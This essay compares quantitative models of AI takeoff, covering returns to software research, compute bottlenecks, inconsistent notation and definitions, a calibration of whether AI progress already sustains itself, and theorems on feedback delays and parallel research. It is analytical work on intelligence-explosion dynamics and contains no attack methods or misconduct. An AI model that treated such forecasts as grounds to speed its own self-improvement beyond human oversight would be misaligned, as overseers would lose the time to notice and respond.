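# Where quantitative models of AI takeoff disagree, and how to find out

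## What takeoff models calculate and what counts as a crux

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff model is a set of equations used to estimate how fast this would happen. The speed matters because it determines how long governments, companies and everyone else would have to notice and respond.

The idea behind the models goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show why it might not. The difficulty of finding new ideas may grow faster than the machines improve, or the process may run short of something that machines cannot supply. The outcome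 depends on quantities that nobody knows well, and the models' results range from a brief burst that fades to years of progress in months.

### How AI research feeds on itself

AI companies employ researchers to improve their systems, and a large part of that work is on software, meaning training methods, data, and code that gets more out of the same chips. AI now does much of this software work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In January 2025 AI wrote a few per cent of the code that Anthropic approved, and by May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. The share of the company's research and development work that AI completed on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August.

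Once AI does the research, better software leads to more research. If a new method halves the computing power (compute, for short) that each AI system doing research needs, the company can run twice as many on the chips it already owns, and they can look for the next improvement. Similar feedback loops run through chip design and chip production, but more slowly. A new chip factory, for example, takes years to build. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the main lag in the software loop at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model.

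The automated workforce could be enormous from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and that an AI system uses around 500,000 of them on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power than today's AI, which may be optimistic. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), say the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand people.

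Even 20 million researchers only guarantee that progress speeds up once. Eth and Davidson use a toy example to show what determines whether it keeps speeding up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers instead, two researchers finish them in a month and a half, and each later doubling comes sooner than the last. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress keeps speeding up only if the number of papers needed per doubling grows by less than a factor of two, because the workforce doubles each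 time.

### What goes in and what comes out

A takeoff model uses measurable quantities to calculate a path of AI progress over time. The modeller supplies the stock of chips, the number of human researchers, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, the share of research tasks that AI can do at each stage, and a rule for how well one input can replace another. The modeller can then read off the number of years between two milestones, or run the model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges to estimate the probability that progress accelerates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls its own model's outputs "conditional forecasts". The phrase fits the output of every takeoff model, since each shows what follows if the inputs and equations are right.

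Five models or groups of models come up again and again in the debate.

- Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, simulates chips, research spending and automation across the economy to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them.
- Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the whole economy in which investment buys compute, compute automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.
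- Forethought's models of 2025 leave the wider economy out and ask whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, an outcome known as a software intelligence explosion.
- The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group, runs from the full automation of coding to superintelligence and gives most weight to research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run and which ideas to pursue.
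- The economics papers of 2026, among them Cunningham and colleagues' and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, use growth theory to derive the conditions under which the loop sustains itself.

### The standard equation

Most of these models share a core that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Call the level of software A. The usual measure is algorithmic efficiency, that is, how little compute it takes to reach a given level of AI performance, so when A doubles the same performance needs half the compute. Call research effort R. In the simplest conceivable model, software improves at a rate proportional to effort:

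dA/dt = δ × R

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises and δ is a constant. Two things are wrong with this. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and get in one another's way, so twice the effort usually yields less than twice the progress. Economists call this stepping on toes, and they capture it by raising R to a power λ (lambda). With λ at 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 41%. The other omission is that people find the easy ideas first. Economists call this fishing out, and they capture it with a number β (beta):

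dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

If β were zero, a constant research staff could improve software by the same percentage every year indefinitely. If β were 1, A would drop out of the right-hand side, and the same staff would add the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. The larger β is, the faster the percentage growth rate falls when research staff is constant.

Both exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output caused by a one per cent change in an input. For example, one per cent more research effort makes software improve λ per cent faster.

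Now let AI supply all the labour. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step plainly: on a fixed amount of compute C, the quantity of research labour is C × A, because doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the chips can run. Put C × A in place of R, divide both sides by A to get the percentage growth rate of software, and the result is

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

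Whether growth speeds up or slows down depends on the last exponent. Each improvement in software raises the growth rate if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller. If the two are exactly equal, growth is exponential. Modellers usually express the condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, and call r the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the toy example, r is about 0.63 in the version that fizzles and about 1.7 in the version that accelerates.

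The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but not how quickly. Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. Software at first doubles every 4.5 months, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start. But a λ of 1.40 means that researchers help one another more than they get in one another's way, while Ord and Tadepalli both follow the usual theory and cap λ at 1. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The example also assumes full automation, a constant r and no shortage of compute or data.

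### The three disputed quantities

The returns to software research come first because they determine whether the bare loop speeds up or slows down. Software can still improve a lot when these returns, r, are below 1. Eth and Davidson describe a case with r at 0.7 in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This is a fizzle by the standard definition, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a bit under a year.

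The substitution above treats labour as the only input to research, but researchers also need chips to run experiments, so compute can become a bottleneck. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, written σ (sigma), which measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is near 0, adding a million AI researchers without adding chips hardly raises research effort, however good the software gets. The loop then stalls even if the returns to software research are high. If σ is above 1, extra thinking can make up for missing experiments, perhaps because researchers learn to get more out of small tests. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on σ mixed.

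The remaining dispute is about two ceilings. One is the ceiling on research automation, the largest share of AI research that AI can do without people. How tightly it limits research output depends on how well research tasks can substitute for one another. Suppose that AI can do 90% of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people must do the rest. If no task can substitute for any other, total output can never exceed ten times what the people would manage alone, because the most they can do is all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.61, as in Tadepalli's calibration, Tadepalli's formula puts the limit at about 370 times.

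The ceiling on software efficiency is the most that better software can achieve on fixed hardware. Without a ceiling, the standard equation breaks down whenever r exceeds 1. In Chan and colleagues' example, the ever-shorter doublings add up to about 19 months, at which point A would be infinite. Ord doubts that anybody in the field believes this would happen, but argues that the equation can still describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over. Forethought guesses that training efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, beyond the first AI that matches top human experts, though it is very uncertain about the number. Some components have much less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency and so can improve only twofold.

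### What makes an assumption a crux

Two forecasters who compare their models will find dozens of differences, most of which have little effect on their forecasts. A crux is an assumption they disagree about, where settling the disagreement would bring their forecasts substantially closer.

Tadepalli's model illustrates both tests. In this model, AI progress comes through capability (the share of research tasks AI can do) and efficiency (the research output per unit of compute on the tasks AI already does). Each has its own returns, and progress keeps accelerating only if both exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Someone who put capability returns at 2 would disagree with Tadepalli about that number but reach the same conclusion, so it is not a crux between them. The speed of efficiency progress does affect the conclusion. Published estimates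 of it differ by an order of magnitude, and in Tadepalli's simulations learning it would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Forecasters must also disagree about an assumption for it to be a crux. In the standard equation, the whole takeoff takes twice as long if the first software doubling takes twice as long. But if two forecasters both assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, that assumption cannot explain why their forecasts differ.

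Disagreements that pass both tests come in four kinds, and they call for different remedies.

**The parties can disagree about a value.** They accept the same equation but put different numbers into it. Cunningham and colleagues list two estimates, 3.5 times and 10 times a year, for how fast algorithmic efficiency improves when all stages of AI development are counted. In the standard equation, r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, provided both grow steadily, so using the higher estimate instead of the lower one multiplies r by about 1.8. Better data could settle the disagreement.

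**The form of the model.** When models use different equations, their disagreement cannot be settled by estimating a number. The standard equation counts only the total quantity of research labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ord objects that no value of r in the standard equation can reproduce the growth path that would result if software improved at a rate of A × log(A). That growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity in finite time.

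Apparent disagreements between takeoff models can come from different definitions. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for λ/β. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but with λ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, Ord's r is 1.4 and Chan and colleagues' is 2. Definitions of "intelligence explosion" also differ. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and Chan and colleagues use it to mean that years of advances take months or less. Growth along Ord's A × log(A) path could easily be an explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, but not in Cunningham and colleagues', because it never reaches infinity in finite time. Estimates of the same quantity can also differ in what they include. One estimate of efficiency gains covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, while another covers everything.

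Takeoff models and forecasts measure different outcomes. In Davidson's model, the median time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them is about three years. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measured takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, and Davidson's best guess for that interval is less than a year. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* also separates the takeoff of capabilities from the takeoff of impact. The researcher Paul Christiano defines takeoff by impact, calling it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, instead forecasts technological progress, with a century's worth in under a decade. These outcomes can differ widely. For example, in Davidson's model, unlimited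 cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed.

Even recent papers that share most of their equations can seem to clash for this reason. Tadepalli finds a software intelligence explosion in 49% of simulations. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by 15% for progress to sustain itself, but has raised it by only around 9% since coding agents arrived. These results are compatible because Tadepalli estimates where growth would head in the long run with chips and human researchers fixed, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether progress already sustains itself. They add that the 9% figure has been rising recently.

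## Translating different models into the same quantities

Takeoff models can appear to disagree when they don't, which is worth checking before anyone collects data to settle the disagreement. Different authors use the same letters and phrases for different things, and some papers that share almost no notation contain the same condition. A few lines of algebra are usually enough to tell whether two models really disagree.

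### Letters that change meaning

Ord's r (1 + λ − β) and Eth and Davidson's r (λ/β) share only their threshold of 1. In Ord's notation, an r of 0.5 means that software improves with the square of time. In Eth and Davidson's, if researchers never duplicate one another's work (λ = 1), an r of 0.5 means that β is 2. Ord's r is then zero, and software improves linearly with time.

Ord's r equals 1 + β × (Eth and Davidson's r − 1), so converting one into the other requires an estimate of β. Two forecasters who agree that Eth and Davidson's r is 3 can still expect takeoffs of quite different speeds, because speed also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson calculate that with r at 3 each doubling of software takes 63% as long as the one before, but they assume that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 79% as long.

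The letter A also has different meanings, though the difference is less obvious. In Ord's equations it measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, which is inference efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues use it for training efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level. Eth and Davidson's "software" is broader than either, because they also count a gain in capability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. Anyone who estimates returns from data on training efficiency and then uses them to predict the number of AI researchers is assuming that training and inference efficiency improve together. Eth and Davidson's evidence for this comes from image recognition, where OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months and inference efficiency every 15. These similar rates support the assumption,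 but they cover only one field, and the measurements end in 2019.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the easiest symbol to misread because different models use it for different things. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) use it for substitution between research labour and compute. Tadepalli's σ of 0.61 is for substitution between research tasks, and "compute" in that model means only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips used for experiments, so the figure is not evidence about compute bottlenecks. A low σ makes a software intelligence explosion less likely in both cases. Automating more tasks helps if the tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but if labour is a poor substitute for experiment compute, research stays short of chips even when every task is automated.

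*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives r and σ different meanings from the other models. Here r is the baseline speed of research, and σ is the rate at which research gets harder as capability rises. In Burtsev's model, a loop is self-amplifying when its "reproduction number" exceeds 1. This number is the boost that better AI gives to later research, multiplied by the fraction of that boost that survives the development process, and divided by σ.

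The standard equation is a special case of Burtsev's model, obtained when we measure capability by the logarithm of efficiency and ignore the delay between an improvement and its effect on research. Burtsev's σ is then β, the boost that survives is λ, and the reproduction number is λ/β, which is Eth and Davidson's r. Burtsev's own r does not affect the threshold, because faster baseline research speeds everything up without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. This mathematical match adds no evidence about the value of λ/β in the real world.

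| Work | Meaning of r | Meaning of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | Exponent, 1 + λ − β | Not used |
| Eth and Davidson | Ratio, λ/β | Not used |
| Tadepalli | Separate ratios for efficiency and capability | Substitution between research tasks |
| Whitfill and Wu | Not compared here | Substitution between compute and research labour |
| Burtsev | Baseline speed of research | Rate at which research gets harder |

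### Phrases that change meaning

People use "recursive self-improvement" in at least three ways. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish them in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, mean any feedback from AI to AI development. Others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic mean an AI system that can design and build its successor without people.

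Recursive self-improvement is already happening under the weakest definition but not under the strongest. Clark has since distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies' productivity compounds. Ord uses the term for everything from slight assistance to full automation, including cases where the gains fizzle out. Whitfill, Cunningham and their co-authors dropped it as a technical term and instead use "self-sustaining acceleration", which means that progress in AI capabilities speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

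Other terms have changed meaning too. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected the field's vocabulary from 1965 onwards and found that most terms appear in only one publication. The shared terms are not much more reliable. In 2021 Tom Davidson defined "explosive growth" as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, use it for faster-than-exponential growth. An economy that grew by a steady 35% a year would be explosive only by the 2021 definition. One whose growth rate rose from 2% to 2.1% and then 2.2%, and kept rising, would meet the 2026 definition long before it met the 2021 one.

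Starting points also differ between papers. Eth and Davidson measure takeoff from when AI can substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. In a companion paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden measure it from when AI can replace each researcher with 30 equally capable systems that each think 30 times as fast, the equivalent of 900 people. A takeoff measured from the second milestone will look shorter even if the two papers describe the same future.

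Different definitions sometimes give the same answer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish self-sustaining acceleration from an "intelligence explosion", but Tadepalli shows that the two conditions coincide in models built from constant elasticities, because growth that accelerates at a sustained proportional rate in these models always reaches infinity in finite time. The conditions differ only for other kinds of equation, such as Ord's A × log(A).

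### Feedback loops as products of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues come close to a common language for these models by drawing each one as a diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps to produce the second. The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, and the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If several loops lead back to the same quantity, their strengths add up. Progress accelerates without outside help when the total is above 1.

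In the baseline model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Suppose a 1% gain in efficiency raises capabilities by 2%, and a 1% gain in capabilities makes algorithms improve 0.3% faster. The strength of this loop is then 2 × 0.3, or 0.6. Existing algorithms also directly affect how easily people find the next ones, and the standard equation represents this effect as 1 − β. Progress accelerates if the two effects add up to more than 1, as when β is 0.5 (0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1), and slows if they add up to less than 1, as when β is 0.8 (0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8).

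They then rearrange the condition into three factors that researchers could measure separately:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is what Eth and Davidson call r. They need only this factor because they start from full automation. When AI does all the research, doubling efficiency doubles research labour, so the other two factors multiply to 1. Today AI does only part of the research, so the claim that r is above 1 and the claim that the loop cannot yet sustain itself may both be true.

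The condition describes one moment, because elasticities can change. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some algorithms than with others, which could cause a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of a hundred but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency almost doubles. Further improvements to the first process then add almost nothing to overall efficiency.

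### Putting numbers in

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. Research effort is harder to measure because it combines people, compute for experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, because a company minimising its costs would spend on each input in proportion to its elasticity. Nobody outside the companies knows these shares, but they hardly matter if every large input grows at about the same rate. The available estimates are two- to threefold a year for staff and 3.3-fold for chips. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of research effort at threefold a year as well, so the return is 1.

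Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI developed to put different AI benchmarks on a common scale. Across models, the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training compute is about 6.5, so each doubling of compute is associated with about 4.5 more points. They assume that doubling efficiency adds the same number of points.

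That leaves the response of research effort to capability, for which they have almost no evidence. They therefore calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to just sustain itself. Their threshold is 15% per point, because 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, which at around 15% per point roughly doubles research effort. With a return of 1, that produces another doubling of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

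For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues use the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Studies at the start of this period had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic engineers in a company survey estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. With these figures, the product of the last two factors is 0.56, so progress would sustain itself only if the return to research were at least about 1.8, rather than just above 1.

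### One changed number reverses the verdict

Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold estimate of efficiency growth, which covers only pretraining. The 3.5-fold and tenfold estimates for all stages of AI development match the rest of the calculation better, because research effort and the index also reflect later stages of training.

With tenfold growth, the return to research becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7% a point. The same 9% is now above the threshold instead of below it, although AI's usefulness to researchers hasn't changed.

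| Efficiency growth per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point | Fourfold productivity gain (9% a point) | Twofold productivity gain (4% a point) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% | Below | Below |
| 3.5× | 1.1 | 13% | Below | Below |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% | Above | Below |

If everything else stays the same, the verdict changes when efficiency grows about sevenfold a year. The two estimates that cover all stages of development fall on either side of that threshold, so the rate of efficiency progress, which researchers still dispute, is a crux by the strictest standard.

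This is weak evidence that AI progress already sustains itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold productivity gain is very likely an overestimate, and even with tenfold efficiency growth, progress would need a gain of at least 3.2-fold to sustain itself. People are also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive raises total research effort by less than four times. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort grew by more than about 3.7-fold a year while efficiency grew tenfold, the loop would again fall below the threshold.

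Correcting other errors could raise the result. The 9% is an average over a period when the benefit per point was probably rising, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17% in the units of their formula, which would pass even the original threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response of research effort to capability. They multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI by a number for how well capability substitutes for extra copies, which they estimate at 0.15 to 0.3 based on research from 2023. With a return of 1, running AI would have to take just over half of the research budget for progress to sustain itself if that number is 0.3, and even the entire budget would fall slightly short if it is 0.15. With a return of 2.1, the required share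 would be between a quarter and a half. The companies do not publish the actual share.

The 6.5 is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes that better algorithms and more compute are interchangeable. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others showing that past algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs. In the extreme case, new algorithms are useless without more compute, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips eventually stalls whatever the other two factors are. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for different ones.

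The calculation also leaves out inference efficiency. Better inference algorithms let a company run more AI researchers, who can then improve training, and this second loop could carry progress over the threshold if the main one fell short. An experiment by METR suggests the second loop is weak for now. AI agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

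In the METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft, which seems right. It is most useful for finding which numbers matter.

### Faster research without a faster economy

Models may also disagree about how fast different capabilities improve, which a single number for capability would hide. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow capabilities that help AI to improve algorithms from the broad capabilities that produce economic value. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If the narrow capabilities accelerate, algorithms can improve faster and faster while most of the economy changes little.

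Narrow progress would probably come first in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics. Whether broad capabilities follow depends on how much of each gain in efficiency carries over to them, and on whether that proportion falls as efficiency rises. It might fall if AI could learn to optimise code from compute alone but needed scarce data to learn other jobs. But an AI system built to do well on research benchmarks might also discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

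Two forecasters could therefore agree on all three factors in the loop and still disagree about what a takeoff would look like from outside.

### When money buys more compute

Everything so far holds the stock of chips fixed, but more capable AI earns money that can buy more chips. Davidson and colleagues add this economic loop to a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI software can speed up chip design, and better chips can speed up software research.

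Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain accelerating growth alone can be strong enough together. For example, suppose there are two research fields, and a 10% improvement in one field's technology speeds up progress in that field by 7% and in the other by 4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration by itself, but a 10% improvement in both speeds up progress in both by 11%, so growth accelerates. For larger networks, Davidson and colleagues arrange these elasticities in a matrix and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures the strength of the whole network. Burtsev applies similar mathematics to companies that learn from one another and finds that the industry can be self-amplifying even if no single company is.

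In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and only 5% automation of other research lead to a mathematical singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent it if automation advances fast enough. This may sound like a flat contradiction of Cunningham and colleagues' "not yet", but it answers a different question. The simulation starts with software research fully automated and lets the economy pay for more inputs. The calibration uses today's partial automation and leaves the economic loops out, partly because they would be slower. (Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.)

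In the original calibration, the software loop has a strength of 0.56, so the economic loops would have to supply 0.44 to bring the total to 1. If extra income bought only training compute, each ECI point would have to raise income by about 7%. Counting the extra compute for experiments and AI researchers would lower that figure.

Whether 7% is plausible depends on whose income it is. For the economy as a whole, it looks far too high. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. For a single AI company, 7% is much more plausible, since AI companies' revenues have grown about threefold a year. But their budgets depend mostly on outside investors, so revenue growth is a poor guide to how much extra compute a more capable model will let them buy.

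### What the companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could release to narrow these uncertainties. The largest gaps concern how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending is divided between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The most useful release on efficiency would be the training compute of models built since 2024, because outside estimates for these models are poor. The most useful release on people would be staff numbers that separate researchers from engineers and junior staff from senior.

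Measuring how well labour can replace experiment compute is harder. The best method would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of each and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. Companies could save money by varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If doubling either alone would help little but doubling both would help a lot, then labour and compute are poor substitutes, and the benefit of adding many AI researchers would soon be limited by the supply of compute.

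## Disagreements about the form of the model

In the standard equation, better software instantly becomes more research labour. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a new model first. The equation contains no such delay, so no values of λ and β can represent the view that it will determine the speed of takeoff. Any method that works by varying the model's inputs will therefore miss this disagreement.

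Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about the equations themselves. Two papers from the summer of 2026 each add a factor that the usual takeoff models leave out. Ord adds the time it takes to complete one round of improvement. Philip Trammell's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

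### Growth that speeds up forever without reaching infinity

When r is above 1, the standard equation sends software to infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord asks how much of this result comes from the equation's shape. The equation makes the speed of progress depend on a fixed power of A, the level of software. Suppose it could be any positive function instead:

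dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, the next small gain takes a time proportional to 1/f(A). Adding up these times from today's level to infinity (an integral of 1/f(A)) gives the time needed to reach infinity. If that time is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

Whether progress becomes infinite by a finite date depends on how quickly its doubling times shrink. If the first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes 48 months, however many doublings there are. If A grows at a rate of A × log(A), its doubling times also keep shrinking, but in the long run they follow a pattern more like 24, 12, 8, 6 and 4.8 months, where the nth doubling takes 1/n as long as the first. On that pattern, ten doublings take about 70 months and a hundred take roughly ten years. The total grows without limit as doublings are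 added, so progress keeps speeding up but never becomes infinite by any finite date.

A × log(A) may look contrived, since it sits in a very thin gap between ordinary exponential growth and growth with a singularity. Ord suggests it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log(A), because researchers learn a little from one another's work. But he concedes that duplicated work or ideas getting harder could easily push growth out of the gap, and that the case would matter little if not for the delays in the feedback loop.

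A singularity can also represent something less extreme than infinite intelligence. Suppose A measures how long an AI system works, on average, before making a mistake. If A goes to infinity, the system has become 100% reliable on that kind of task.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

If a microphone is 30 metres from its speaker, feedback builds up in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. AI research also has steps, which can last for months or years. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, a term also used for populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

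If the generation time is fixed, a singularity is impossible, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be extremely fast. For example, if each round adds A² to the software level A, software grows as an exponential of an exponential, whereas the same rule in a continuous equation would give a singularity.

Ord's theorem says exactly when a singularity is possible in a loop with separate rounds. Two things must both be true:

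- The generation times add up to a finite total, so infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
- Software eventually passes every finite level if the rounds continue forever.

Ord calls the first condition the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes also fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Exceeding one condition cannot make up for missing the other, and how quickly the rounds get shorter matters most. If the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, there is no singularity even if every round multiplies software by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 as long, there is a singularity even if the nth round adds only 1/n to the level of software.

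In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would meet both conditions. If AI did all the work of designing faster computers, each doubling of their speed would halve the time needed for the next. If the first doubling took two years, computers would become infinitely fast after four years.

### What a minimum cycle time would change

If software follows Solomonoff's pattern and each round doubles it, ten doublings and a thousand doublings both take about 48 months. If no round can take less than three months, the first three doublings still take 24, 12 and 6 months, but the next seven take three months each, for a total of 63 months.

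The floor removes the singularity but delays a thousandfold improvement in software, or ten doublings, by only 15 months. That changes the date of the milestone modestly, but it greatly changes how much time there is to react near the end. The last six doublings take 18 months with the floor. Without it they take about three months, and the tenth takes a day and a half. Twenty doublings would take 93 months with the floor and still only 48 without it.

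Ord thinks there is probably some floor on the time each loop takes. Some loops, such as improving the software that lets a model use tools, take seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Better pretraining takes months. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Ord favors a picture in which growth accelerates as AI shortens these loops, then settles into a fast exponential, and finally flattens as it nears a ceiling.

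The height of the floor is uncertain. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow automated research. Companies can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one, and more efficient training would shorten the runs, but nobody knows the limits of either approach.

The example also assumes that each round brings exactly one doubling, but a much larger AI workforce might achieve several in three months. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, consider this possibility by adding a fixed delay to the model that Chan and colleagues use. They prove that any delay, however short, prevents a singularity. Growth is still faster than exponential, because in the long run the number of doublings so far grows by a factor of r (λ/β) during each delay. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, that number itself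 doubles about every six months. Burtsev's model has the same speed limit when research is very fast, although Burtsev derives it differently.

So the theorem rules out less than it might seem to. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of growth. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone can't support that view if "explosion" means years of progress in months, because progress that fast doesn't require a singularity.

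### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, questions how the standard equation treats large numbers of researchers. A company that doubles its factories, workers and materials can at least double its output by duplicating what it already does, but two research teams that do the same work make only one discovery between them.

The exponent λ already allows for some of this, but it applies equally at every scale, so in the equation progress can be arbitrarily fast given enough researchers. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

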